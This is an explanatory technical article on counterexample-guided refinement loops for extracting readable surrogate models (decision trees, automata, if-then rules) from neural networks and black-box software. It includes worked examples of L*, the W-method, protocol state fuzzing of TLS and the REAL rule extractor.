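# Counterexample-guided refinement loops for extracted surrogate models

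## Surrogate models and the refinement loop

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to the answers of a complicated one, in this case a trained neural network called the source network. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, an automaton or a short program. It should give the same answers as the network, including its mistakes, in a form that a person can read from top to bottom. Researchers have extracted trees and rules from networks since the early 1990s, according to a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022) of models that combine the two. A counterexample-guided refinement loop improves the surrogate after the first fit. A search procedure looks for inputs on which the surrogate and the network differ. The loop adds these counterexamples to the data, rebuilds the surrogate and searches again.

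### Why replace a network with a tree

A network stores what it has learned in a large number of numerical weights, and reading them tells a person very little. A decision tree reaches its answer by a path of tests ("is this feature above that threshold?") from the root to a leaf, which anyone can follow. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a seven-node tree from a learned policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. This rule is lopsided because training had hardly explored the states in which the cart moves right; an animation showed that the cart drifts left at the start. The tree is a rough copy (its estimated reward was 152.3, against 200 for the policy), but it was good enough to reveal the bias.

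The same paper describes neural networks trained to classify wines by origin, about half of which did well and the rest badly. The feature "chlorides" appeared almost only in trees extracted from the bad networks. Bastani and colleagues also trained a random forest, an ensemble of many trees that is about as opaque as a network, to predict whether a cancer recurs within 24 months. They planted an error by leaving the time to recurrence among its inputs. That feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted, and at the top of six.

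The general task has a compact form. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, writes it as choosing, from a readable class of models, the surrogate *g* that minimises

L(g, h) + λ·R(g),

where *h* is the complicated model, L penalises disagreement between the two, R penalises size or complexity, and λ sets how much disagreement one will tolerate for a simpler model. A surrogate is therefore a compromise from the start, and whatever an inspector reads off it holds for the network only as far as the two agree.

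### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Fidelity is the usual measure of that agreement. For a source network N, a surrogate S and a distribution D over inputs,

Fidelity_D(S, N) = Pr[S(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from D.

In practice, one estimates fidelity as the fraction of test inputs on which S and N agree. Accuracy compares a model's predictions with the true values, while fidelity compares the surrogate's predictions with those of the model it copies (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019, *Concept Tree*). Fidelity can be modest even when the surrogate looks sensible. In *Concept Tree*, surrogate trees of at most ten nodes, fitted to a random forest on 134 economic indicators, agreed with the forest on 65 to 76 per cent of held-out cases.

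Fidelity depends on the input distribution D as well as on the network and the surrogate. Take a source network with three binary inputs, x1, x2 and x3, that outputs yes when at least two of them are 1. Suppose the surrogate is the rule "yes if x1 is 1". If x1 and x2 are always equal under D, fidelity is 100 per cent. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the surrogate fails on 011 and 100, and fidelity is 75 per cent. If D is uniform over the four inputs where x1 and x2 differ, fidelity is 50 per cent.

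A surrogate can score highly on a test set and still disagree with the original model, for two reasons. The first is sampling error. A surrogate that agrees with the original on all of 1,000 random test inputs could still, at 95 per cent confidence, differ from it on up to about three in every thousand inputs from the same distribution. The second is that the test inputs may come from the wrong distribution, and a larger test set from that distribution does not fix this.

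There is decent experimental evidence for the second problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on strings of balanced brackets, then compressed the vectors that one layer uses to decide which earlier brackets to attend to. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On patterns not seen in training, the original stayed almost perfect and the copy deviated considerably. A different simplification deviated in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than those in training. These copies are simplified networks rather than trees, but the problem is not specific to networks. *Faithful to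 What?* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in a linear surrogate of a network that predicts house prices in California. The surrogate's fidelity score held steady on ordinary test data and on the highest-income tenth of homes, but fell to 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth, a drop that an average over all homes would have hidden.

Even perfect fidelity would mean only that the surrogate gives the same outputs as the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so a mechanism missing from the surrogate may still be present in the original. For example, an exact tree for the three-input function does no addition, but the network may well compute x1 + x2 + x3 and compare the sum with a threshold.

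### Queries, counterexamples and oracles

The vocabulary of refinement loops comes from the theory of exact learning, in which a learner identifies a concept by querying an oracle, a source of answers that it can consult without knowing how the answers are produced. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied it to neural networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their surrogates are deterministic finite automata (DFAs), machines with finitely many states that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it.

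A DFA is easiest to grasp as a drawing. Consider one with two circles, Even and Odd. An arrow from outside marks Even as the start, and a double outline shows that the machine accepts any string that ends there. Each circle has an arrow labelled *a* that loops back to it, and arrows labelled *b* run from Even to Odd and from Odd to Even. The machine therefore accepts exactly the strings with an even number of *b*s. For example, it accepts *abba*, which takes it through Even, Even, Odd, Even and Even, and rejects *ab*, which ends in Odd.

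Suppose someone has trained a network on this language and wants to know whether the drawing describes the network. A membership query runs the network once on a chosen input, such as *abba*, and returns its answer. An equivalence query checks whether a whole surrogate, called the hypothesis, matches the network on every input. It returns either yes or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the network give different answers. If the network miscounts in long strings, a string of forty *b*s might be a counterexample. The drawing would then describe the language correctly but still be a bad surrogate for the network. L*, a 1987 algorithm for learning DFAs, needs both kinds of query.

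A network can easily answer membership queries, but not equivalence queries, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues considered an exact answer likely to be intractable for the recurrent networks they studied. A refinement loop therefore replaces the equivalence query with a counterexample oracle, a procedure that searches for disagreements between the network and the surrogate and reports any it finds. This search is useful even when ordinary tests look perfect. In that paper, it found simple strings that were misclassified by networks that had scored 100 per cent on training and test data.

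### The loop, and two rounds by hand

With these parts the loop is short.

1. Choose some starting inputs, query the network N on each, and store the input–answer pairs as the data set.
2. Fit a hypothesis H to the data set.
3. Search for an input x on which H(x) and N(x) differ.
4. If the search finds none, stop and return H.
5. Otherwise add x with the answer N(x) to the data set and go back to step 2.

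The three-input network serves as an example. The surrogate is the decision tree with the fewest tests that fits all the data, with ties going to the tree that tests x1 earliest, then x2. The search checks inputs in counting order (000, 001, 010 and so on) and stops at the first one on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The starting data are the four inputs where x1 and x2 are equal: 000 and 001 (no), 110 and 111 (yes).

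A single test fits the four initial data points, so the first hypothesis, H1, is "yes if x1 is 1". The search finds that the network and H1 agree on 000, 001 and 010, and stops at 011, where the network outputs yes and H1 outputs no. The loop adds 011 to the data and rebuilds the surrogate. A single test still fits all five data points, but it must now be on x2, so H2 is "yes if x2 is 1".

In the second round the search stops at 010, where the network outputs no and H2 outputs yes. The smallest tree that fits all six data points now has three tests. This tree, H3, outputs yes if x1 is 1, and otherwise outputs yes only if x2 and x3 are both 1.

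| Input | Network | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no | no |
| 010 | no | no | **yes** | no |
| 011 | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| 100 | no | **yes** | no | **yes** |
| 101 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Bold marks a disagreement. The first repair corrected 011, as intended, and also 100, which nobody had checked. But it introduced errors on 010 and 101, which H1 had got right, so fidelity over the eight inputs stayed at 75 per cent. The second repair raised fidelity to 87.5 per cent and tripled the number of tests in the tree. Two more rounds, with 100 and then 101 as the counterexamples, bring the tree to five tests and full agreement.

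The search had already queried the network on 010 in the first round, but the loop discarded the answer because H1 agreed with it. If the loop had also stored answers that agreed with H1, it would have gone straight from H1 to H3.

The five steps leave several choices open. The surrogate class comes first because it limits the rest. A DFA has a fixed number of states and cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so if a network does track them, no DFA will match it on every string. The oracle may sample at random, use the network's internals to guide its search, or call a solver. Once it finds a counterexample, a local patch corrects the surrogate only at or near that input, while a global refit uses all the enlarged data. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), which builds fast surrogates for slow simulations, pools new and old data and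 rebuilds the surrogate without changing the type of model. It mentions changing the type, for instance from linear to non-linear, as a more drastic option.

A size limit keeps the surrogate readable but can make full agreement impossible. A tree limited to one test cannot exceed 75 per cent agreement with the three-input network, whatever counterexamples the loop finds. The loop also needs a stopping rule. Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size and returned the latest hypothesis when a limit was reached. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language models propose the hypotheses, and the loop runs until the learner finds the target or uses up a fixed number of attempts. Readers of the final surrogate need to know whether the loop stopped because it ran out of budget or because its search found no counterexample.

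### Labelling, searching and proving

People often describe three different activities as "checking the surrogate against the network", and they support very different conclusions.

Labelling means querying the network on more inputs to get more data to fit. Bastani and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the training inputs, draw new inputs from it and have the model label them, so that every split in the tree is based on many examples. TREPAN, a tree extractor from the mid-1990s, also queries the network for extra labels. This kind of sampling does not target inputs where the current tree is wrong. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the tree that a greedy learner would build if it knew the model's answers over the whole distribution. That tree may still differ from the model, and more labels will not remove the difference.

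Searching starts from a particular hypothesis and tries to break it. The counterexample oracle in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) is a clean instance. It draws random inputs, returns the first on which automaton and network differ, and replies "equivalent" if it meets none. At the i-th equivalence query it draws

n(i) = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

inputs. The probability that it ever passes an automaton that differs from the network on more than a share ε of the distribution is then at most δ, over all the queries together. For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent the first query takes 369 draws and the tenth 993. That is a real guarantee and a cheap one, but "equivalent" here means "probably differs on less than one input in a hundred, under the distribution that we sampled", which in that work is uniform over tree-shaped inputs. Rare disagreements can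 survive it, and so can common ones if the inputs that matter come from elsewhere.

Proving that a surrogate matches the original model means showing that the two agree on every input in a stated set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies surrogates for single layers of language models, which developers usually check only on ordinary text. An attack on such a surrogate finds one bad input, which gives a lower bound on the worst mismatch but can't rule out a larger one. A formal verifier computes an upper bound that holds for every input in a defined neighbourhood, and the true worst case lies between the two bounds.

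Exact proofs are possible when the models are simple enough. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) credits this method to Shih, Darwiche and Choi. The method learns a decision diagram (a tree whose branches may merge again) and answers the equivalence queries with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. In outline, the formula encodes the condition that the diagram and the network differ. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the two are equal on the region that the formula covers.

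The difficulty of checking whether two models are equivalent depends heavily on the type of model. Comparing two decision trees takes polynomial time, according to the *Combinatorial Optimization* survey, but deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a given ensemble of trees is already NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The survey also describes a loop for pruning tree ensembles that adds counterexamples until the pruned ensemble provably matches the original on every possible input.

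In the three-input example, searching was equivalent to proving because the search could check all eight inputs. With thirty binary inputs, there are more than a billion combinations. The example also reached full agreement only once the data set held the network's answer on every possible input, which no loop on a network of useful size will achieve. Success on larger networks therefore depends on how much each counterexample corrects beyond itself. If a rebuild that absorbs one disagreement also corrects many untried inputs, the surrogate may converge on the network's behaviour. If it fixes that input and little else, or moves the error elsewhere as the first repair did, the search can keep finding disagreements for as long as it runs, while the surrogate grows. The central question about refinement loops is which of these happens with real networks.

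## Learning automata of black-box software

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is a refinement loop that provably converges if the system behaves like a finite automaton and every equivalence query returns a correct answer. It ends with an automaton that matches the system on every string, and the system's size limits the number of rounds. Engineers have used L* and its descendants to recover models of network protocols, bank cards and control software, often without seeing any source code. As with neural networks, nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly for these systems, and the substitutes engineers use are the closest precedent for a counterexample oracle on a neural network.

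### The observation table

L* needs a way to tell whether two strings lead to the same state. Suppose the target language is the set of strings over *a* and *b* in which the number of *a*s is a multiple of three. The strings *a* and *abb* can lead to the same state, because appending the same suffix to both gives either two accepted strings or two rejected ones. The strings *a* and *aa* must lead to different states, because appending *a* gives *aa*, which is rejected, and *aaa*, which is accepted. The appended *a* is called a separating suffix. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if grouping together strings that no suffix separates produces finitely many groups, those groups are the states of the smallest DFA for the language.

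L* cannot try every suffix, so it starts with a short list and extends it when it proves too short. It records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell holds the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix (1 for accept, 0 for reject). The prefixes in the upper rows represent states of the automaton being built. The lower rows, called the frontier, extend those prefixes by one letter and determine the transitions between states. At the start, the empty string ε is the only upper prefix and the only suffix.

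1. Fill the empty cells with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every frontier row equals some upper row. If one does not, it is a state that the automaton lacks. Move it to the upper rows and go back to step 1.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter. If they do not, that letter, followed by the suffix in whose column they now differ, separates them. Add it as a new column and go back to step 1.
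4. Read off the hypothesis. Each distinct upper row is a state, which accepts if its entry under ε is 1. The arrow for a letter leads from a prefix to the state whose row equals that of the prefix plus the letter.
5. Make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, add the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper rows and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

On the multiple-of-three target, the row for ε starts as 1. The frontier rows are 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. No upper row equals 0, so the table is not closed, and *a* moves to the upper rows. The frontier gains *aa* and *ab*, both 0, and the table is now closed. The first hypothesis, A1, has two states. It starts in the accepting state and moves permanently to the rejecting state on the first *a*, so it accepts exactly the strings that contain no *a*.

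The equivalence query returns *aaa*, which the target accepts and A1 rejects. L* adds *aa* and *aaa* to the upper rows (*a* is there already). The rows for *a* and *aa* are both 0, but after one more *a* they differ, since *aa* has 0 and *aaa* has 1. The table is inconsistent, and the missing suffix is *a*. With that second column it looks like this:

| Prefix | Role | Suffix ε | Suffix *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
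| ε | upper | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | upper | 0 | 0 |
| *aa* | upper | 0 | 1 |
| *aaa* | upper | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | frontier | 1 | 0 |
| *ab* | frontier | 0 | 0 |
| *aab* | frontier | 0 | 1 |
| *aaaa* | frontier | 0 | 0 |
| *aaab* | frontier | 1 | 0 |

The upper rows contain three different patterns, so the second hypothesis, A2, has three states. Each *a* moves it to the next state in a cycle, and each *b* leaves it where it is. The second equivalence query confirms that A2 is the target. The run took membership queries on 14 different strings.

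### One counterexample, infinitely many corrections

A1 misclassified the infinitely many strings in which the number of *a*s is a positive multiple of three, including 340 of the 1,024 strings of length ten. After a single counterexample, a string of three letters, the loop produced a hypothesis that was correct on every string.

This happened because the counterexample *aaa* showed that A1 had merged two different states, and L* split them instead of storing *aaa* as an exception. The split changed the path of every string that passes through those states. The decision tree for the three-input network, by contrast, needed all eight inputs in its data.

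The same structure limits the number of rounds. Suppose the smallest DFA for the target has n states. If two upper rows differ, then the target gave different answers when the same suffix followed the two prefixes, so the prefixes must lead to different states of that DFA. The table therefore never has more than n distinct upper rows. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) gives this bound as the reason the algorithm terminates. Every counterexample contains a suffix that separates two strings the hypothesis had merged, so every failed equivalence query adds at least one state. The first hypothesis has at least one state, so after n − 1 failures the hypothesis has n states and must be correct, because another failure would require more than n.

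The target in the example has three states, so up to two equivalence queries could have failed. Only one did, because the closedness check found the second state without a counterexample.

The argument applies only if some DFA describes the target exactly. Each failure adds a state, but the bound does not guarantee that the next hypothesis agrees with the target more often than the last.

### How much of a counterexample to use

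Adding every prefix of a long counterexample to the table wastes membership queries. Random testing may well return a string of a thousand letters of which only a few matter, and L* would then add as many as a thousand upper rows and query each of them with every suffix. Rivest and Schapire showed in 1993 that adding one suffix of the counterexample is enough. For a counterexample of length m, a binary search finds this suffix with a number of membership queries proportional to log m, according to *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (2014), so a thousand letters take about ten queries.

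The search replaces the first i letters of the counterexample with the prefix that represents the state the hypothesis reaches on them, then queries the target on the result. When i = 0, the query is the counterexample itself. When i = m, the length of the counterexample, the query is the representative of the final state, and the target's answer matches the hypothesis's answer on the counterexample. The target's answers to these two queries differ, so its answer must change at some i in between, and the letters not yet replaced after that change form a separating suffix.

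For *aaa* and A1, the query strings for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are *aaa*, *aaa*, *aa* and *a*, with answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The answer changes from 1 to 0 between i = 1 and i = 2, which leaves the suffix *a*. The consistency check found the same suffix, but now only the row for *aa* has to move up, and the run needs 11 different strings instead of 14.

Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) prove a general limit for L* with this kind of search. With n states, s letters in the alphabet and a longest counterexample of m letters, the number of membership queries is at most

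n²(1 + s) + n·log m.

The number is about 32 for the example. It grows with the square of the number of states and only slowly with the length of counterexamples.

Adding a single suffix may not be enough to correct the hypothesis, though. Suppose the target is the set of strings of *a*s whose length is not a multiple of four. The first hypothesis accepts every string except the empty one, so *aaaa* is a counterexample. The binary search returns the suffix *aa*, which splits off a third state, but the new automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the old one. The learner has to process *aaaa* a second time to find the suffix *a*, which adds the fourth state and makes the automaton correct. Angluin's method, which uses all the prefixes, needs only one round. A refinement can therefore enlarge the surrogate without correcting any errors, even in a loop that is certain to converge.

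Later learners mostly store the evidence differently. TTT, from Isberner and colleagues, replaces the table with a tree of separating suffixes and queries each string only with the suffixes that help place it in a state. It also replaces the long suffixes left by long counterexamples with shorter ones. Its worst case is the same as that of Rivest and Schapire's method, but on a large benchmark of protocols, control software and circuits it used on average 3.9 times fewer input symbols than L*. The newer L# keeps every answer in a single tree of prefixes and looks for nodes that are "apart", meaning that some string leads from them to opposite answers. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, argue that such a tree leaves more ways to make progress than a table does. These improvements save membership queries but do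 not address the equivalence query.

### Replacing the equivalence query

For black-box software, too, no procedure can answer equivalence queries exactly in general, as Frohme (2019) points out in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*. Testers therefore approximate them with many membership queries. They may draw strings at random, with the statistical guarantee described earlier, or compute a conformance test from the hypothesis.

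The standard conformance test is the W-method, due to Chow. Its user assumes that the system has at most k more states than the hypothesis. Every test string then has three parts:

- a string that takes the hypothesis to one of its states;
- any string of at most k + 1 letters;
- a suffix from a set W that contains, for every two states of the hypothesis, a suffix that separates them.

The middle parts of the tests try every transition and can reach up to k hidden states, and the last parts check which state the system has reached. If the system gives the predicted answer on every test, this proves that it is equivalent to the hypothesis on all strings, provided it has at most k hidden states.

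A1 shows how much the choice of k matters. The strings ε and *a* reach its two states, and ε alone separates them. With k = 0, the W-method produces five test strings, ε, *a*, *b*, *aa* and *ab*. A1 passes on all five, although it is wrong on about a third of long strings. With k = 1, there are eleven test strings, including *aaa*, which A1 gets wrong.

The cost rises steeply with k. A hypothesis with n states over s letters needs up to

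n · |W| · (1 + s + s² + … + s^(k+1))

test strings, where |W| is the number of suffixes in W. For A2, with three states, two letters and two suffixes, that is 42 strings for k = 1, 762 for k = 5 and 24,570 for k = 10. With eight letters, every extra state multiplies the cost by roughly eight. Building a hypothesis is cheap by comparison, since the number of membership queries grows only linearly with the alphabet. In practice the check is the bottleneck.

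A combination lock is an extreme example of this problem. Suppose a system accepts one four-digit code and rejects every other string of digits. L* starts with a hypothesis that rejects everything, which is right on 9,999 of the 10,000 four-digit strings. The W-method does not test the code until k = 3, when it uses 11,111 strings. An eight-digit code would require k = 7 and more than 111 million strings. In *Grey-Box Learning of Register Automata*, Garhewal, Vaandrager and colleagues (2020) regard such locks as completely out of reach for learners that have access only to inputs and outputs. Their learner also records which comparisons a Python program makes on its inputs during a run. With this information it could learn the locks, and on other programs it needed almost two orders of magnitude fewer inputs. A neural network contains no such explicit comparisons with a stored code, but its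 weights and activations can be inspected, and some of the oracles for networks use them in a similar way.

A written specification can also supply counterexamples. In black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, a model checker (a program that tests whether an automaton satisfies a stated property) checks each hypothesis before conformance testing. If the hypothesis violates a property, the model checker returns a string that shows the violation, and the tester runs that string on the real system. If the system also violates the property, the tester has found a bug; otherwise, the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, found with a single run of the system.

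### What testers found in real protocols

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, suits automata learning because a handshake consists of messages in a prescribed order. De Ruiter and Poll applied an L* variant to nine implementations in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015). The models were Mealy machines, automata that emit an output at every step instead of accepting or rejecting at the end. For servers, the alphabet had eight abstract messages, such as "ClientHello" and "Finished", and a hand-written program translated each into real network packets. They approximated equivalence queries with the W-method, choosing k in advance.

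Their one change to it was to skip longer versions of any sequence that has already closed the TLS connection, because every later message gets the same reply. On one version of GnuTLS, this cut the number of test sequences by a factor of more than fifteen.

| Implementation | States | Membership queries | Test sequences for equivalence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
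| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| mbed TLS 1.3.10 | 8 | 520 | 2,939 | 39 min |

In de Ruiter and Poll's study, checking the hypotheses took three to six times as many runs as building them, even with the shortcut. The slowest implementation took more than eight hours.

They found new security flaws in three of the nine, GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the Java Secure Socket Extension, by checking the automata for states that should not be there and unexpected routes to the exchange of data. The model of GnuTLS 3.3.8 contained a "shadow" copy of the handshake, which a client entered by sending a heartbeat message (a signal that keeps a connection alive) before the handshake was over. The handshake then carried on normally but failed at the last step. In the code, the server collects all handshake messages in a buffer so that it can compute a hash of them at the end, and the heartbeat message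 emptied that buffer. The shadow states were gone in version 3.3.12. The Java model had two routes to the exchange of data instead of one. On the irregular route, client and server both took the connection to be secure, but anyone on the line could read and alter the traffic.

Flaws of this kind can be confirmed even if the model is incomplete, because each suspicious route is a concrete sequence of messages that testers can replay against the real server. The absence of a suspicious route is much weaker evidence, since it depends on the chosen k and on the translation program. The translation program matters because behaviour that the eight abstract messages cannot trigger will never appear in the model.

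Other studies produced even smaller automata. An earlier project on bank cards, to which de Ruiter and Poll also contributed, took between 855 and 1,696 queries per card and produced models of four to eight states. It revealed no new vulnerabilities but showed that cards implementing the same MasterCard standard behaved differently. The researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys of a handheld reader used in online banking. The four-state model of one version confirmed a known flaw, and the three-state model of its successor confirmed that the flaw had been fixed.

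At Philips, Schuts and colleagues used learned models to compare an old and a rewritten version of a program that starts up and shuts down a radiology system. They learned an automaton of each version and compared the automata, because a computer can compare automata exactly but not the programs themselves. When the automata differed on a string, they ran it on both programs. If a program and its model disagreed, the model was wrong and the string went back to the learner. The comparison therefore also produced counterexamples for refining both models, on inputs where a model's error would have affected the result. If both models matched their programs, the programs differed, and the engineers corrected one of them. They found faults in the old version as well as the new one.

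### Incomplete answers and advice

In this literature, the "teacher" is whatever answers the queries. The classical setting assumes that every membership query has one right answer, but several recent learners do not make that assumption.

Laumen and colleagues look for the smallest DFA that accepts every string in one set and rejects every string in another. For all other strings, the teacher returns "don't care". Even when both sets are regular, deciding whether such a DFA with a given number of states exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm uses a solver to find an automaton with at most n states that fits every answer so far, and raises n only when none exists, so a counterexample enlarges the hypothesis only when necessary. Their program solved almost all problems in an established benchmark within 200 seconds each, while an earlier L*-based method solved about half.

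Marking malformed inputs as "don't care" helps when extracting a readable surrogate, because the automaton can then ignore them. A network trained on well-formed inputs still gives some answer on malformed ones, and an automaton may need many states to reproduce those answers. With "don't care" inputs, however, fidelity means agreement only on the remaining inputs, and the surrogate leaves out any strange behaviour outside them.

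Stan and colleagues handle a subtler kind of incompleteness. In one example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track of even length and move in step, in opposite directions. The aim is to prove that they never collide, whatever the length. A proof can be a set of positions that contains every starting position, contains no collision and is closed under moves. Many sets would work, so there may be no definite answer to whether a particular position belongs. The teacher can still supply facts of the form "if this position is in the set, so is that one". The learner encodes these facts and the gaps in its table as one logical formula, which a solver uses to fill the gaps. The learner also extends Rivest and Schapire's search to counterexamples that are pairs of strings. The automaton it returns is valid but not necessarily the smallest.

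Advice gives the learner extra information when the teacher is slow or expensive to query. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025), the user supplies rewriting rules under which two strings are interchangeable. A natural rule for a protocol is that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. For the multiple-of-three target, a rule that allows any *b* to be deleted reduces both *aab* and *aba* to *aa*, and the run with Rivest and Schapire's search then needs five strings instead of 11.

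Rules can replace equivalence queries too. For each rule and each state, the program checks whether the hypothesis reaches the same state on both sides of the rule. Suppose a second rule allows the deletion of *aaa*. A1 goes from its start state to the rejecting state on *aaa* but stays in the start state on the empty string, so it must be wrong about one of the two strings, and a membership query determines which. The rule has produced the counterexample *aaa* without any search. Fica and Otop report substantial savings in queries, but warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. If the rule had allowed the deletion of *aa*, the learner would have inferred, without a query, that the target accepts *aa*.

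This risk arises with neural networks because the user's advice usually describes the task, which the network may have learned imperfectly. For example, "deleting a *b* changes nothing" is true of the language but may be false of a network that loses count after a long run of *b*s. A learner that relies on this rule would skip the queries that reveal the fault. The rule does less harm if the learner uses it only to check hypotheses, because a membership query to the network then settles every disagreement the rule turns up.

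### What a neural network lacks

*Model Learning*, a survey by Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), lists three assumptions behind this style of automata learning: a finite automaton can model the system, the learner knows the alphabet, which is fixed, and an oracle exists that knows the system. A network that reads strings and accepts or rejects them has a fixed alphabet. It is also more convenient for membership queries than most software. A tester must return a device to its initial state before each query, and Frohme describes cases in which this means restarting a slow simulator. A network starts every string afresh with no extra work and can process many strings at once.

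The reasoning behind the table also applies to networks. L* gives a surrogate two states only when the network has given different outputs for them on some suffix, so every distinction between states reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour.

The two cases differ in how reasonable it is to assume a finite automaton. Moeller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), who learn models of how networks route packets in *Active Learning of Symbolic NetKAT Automata*, consider L* most applicable when a system can reasonably be assumed to be finite-state, or approximately so. Router programs qualify because engineers deliberately keep them simple enough to run at full line speed. The TLS specification has a short list of steps, so a tester has some reason to believe that three or four extra states are plenty.

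Nobody writes such a specification for a trained neural network. An automaton for the language it was trained on may need only three states, but the network may miscount on long strings, and an automaton that reproduces those errors could need hundreds. The network may also match no finite automaton, a possibility covered in the later discussion of convergence. In either case n is unknown, so the limit of n − 1 failed equivalence queries cannot be computed.

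The W-method also has this problem, because there is no basis for choosing k. A pass proves that the hypothesis matches the network only if the network is within the bound, and there is no reason to think it is. Raising k is feasible for an alphabet of two letters, but for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even k = 1 requires about 2.5 billion middle parts for every state of the hypothesis. Extractors for recurrent networks therefore keep Angluin's learner but look for counterexamples by other means. A counterexample still proves that the surrogate had merged states that are distinct in the network, but it does not show how many such merged states remain.

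## Querying a network to build rules and trees

A network that diagnoses heart disease takes a fixed list of features as input instead of a string, so its surrogate is usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. Early extractors searched for valid rules one at a time. With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ rules to try, since a rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion rules. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, instead treated extraction as a learning problem in which the learner queries the network, much as L* queries a protocol implementation.

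### Growing a rule from one example

Their method, which *Understanding the data* lists under the name REAL (Rule Extraction As Learning), builds a separate list of rules for each class.

1. Draw an example and ask the network for its class.
2. If a rule for that class already covers the example, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, write a new rule that requires every feature value of the example.
4. Try deleting each condition in turn. Keep the deletion if the network gives the same class to every input that the shorter rule covers.
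5. Add the rule to the list for that class and go back to step 1, until a stopping criterion holds.

Step 4 needs a subset query, which asks whether the network gives one particular class to every input in a region.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes a small network on which one can follow the steps by hand. It has five binary inputs and outputs yes when 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 is greater than 9 (x4 has no effect). Suppose REAL first draws 11010, for which the sum is 10 and the answer is yes. The new rule starts with all five values. Without the condition on x1 it would also cover 01010, where the sum is only 4, so that condition stays. The condition on x2 stays for the same reason. Those on x3 and x4 can go. The condition that x5 is 0 has to stay, because 11001 gives a sum of 6. The finished rule covers four inputs, and two more examples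 complete the list:

| Example drawn | Rule for "yes" after the deletions | "Yes" inputs covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 11010 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x5 = 0 | 4 of 8 |
| 11101 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | 6 of 8 |
| 10110 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1, x5 = 0 | 8 of 8 |

REAL reproduces the network on all 32 inputs after three examples and fifteen subset queries. If an input that no rule covers counts as "no", then each of the three examples was a counterexample when it arrived, and REAL behaves like a small refinement loop. Each repair also covered inputs other than its counterexample. No repair could introduce an error, because the subset queries had established that the network outputs "yes" throughout the region the repair covered. The decision tree in the first worked example was repaired without this check, and its first repair made it wrong on two inputs it had classified correctly.

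This guarantee depends on correct answers to the subset queries. For a single-layer network, these are easy to compute by setting every free input to its least favourable value and taking the sum. Hidden layers make the queries much harder to answer. One family of methods gives each free input its full range and computes each unit's resulting range, layer by layer, as if the hidden units varied independently, which they rarely do. If two hidden units both copy x1 and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but the method reports a range from −1 to 1. Such a method never approves a wrong rule but can reject a correct one, in which case REAL would keep conditions it could have dropped and produce more, narrower rules.

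Even with perfect answers to its queries, the method can produce a long list of rules. A network that outputs yes when at least five of ten features are true needs 252 conjunctive rules, one for each choice of five features. Craven and Shavlik therefore also described a version that extracts m-of-n rules, which require at least m of n listed conditions to be true, so that a single 5-of-10 rule can replace all 252.

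Craven later replaced subset queries with membership queries, which take less computation and work on almost any model. Craven also replaced rule lists with trees, because a tree gives an answer for every input, whereas the regions that a rule extractor has missed become harder and harder to locate.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

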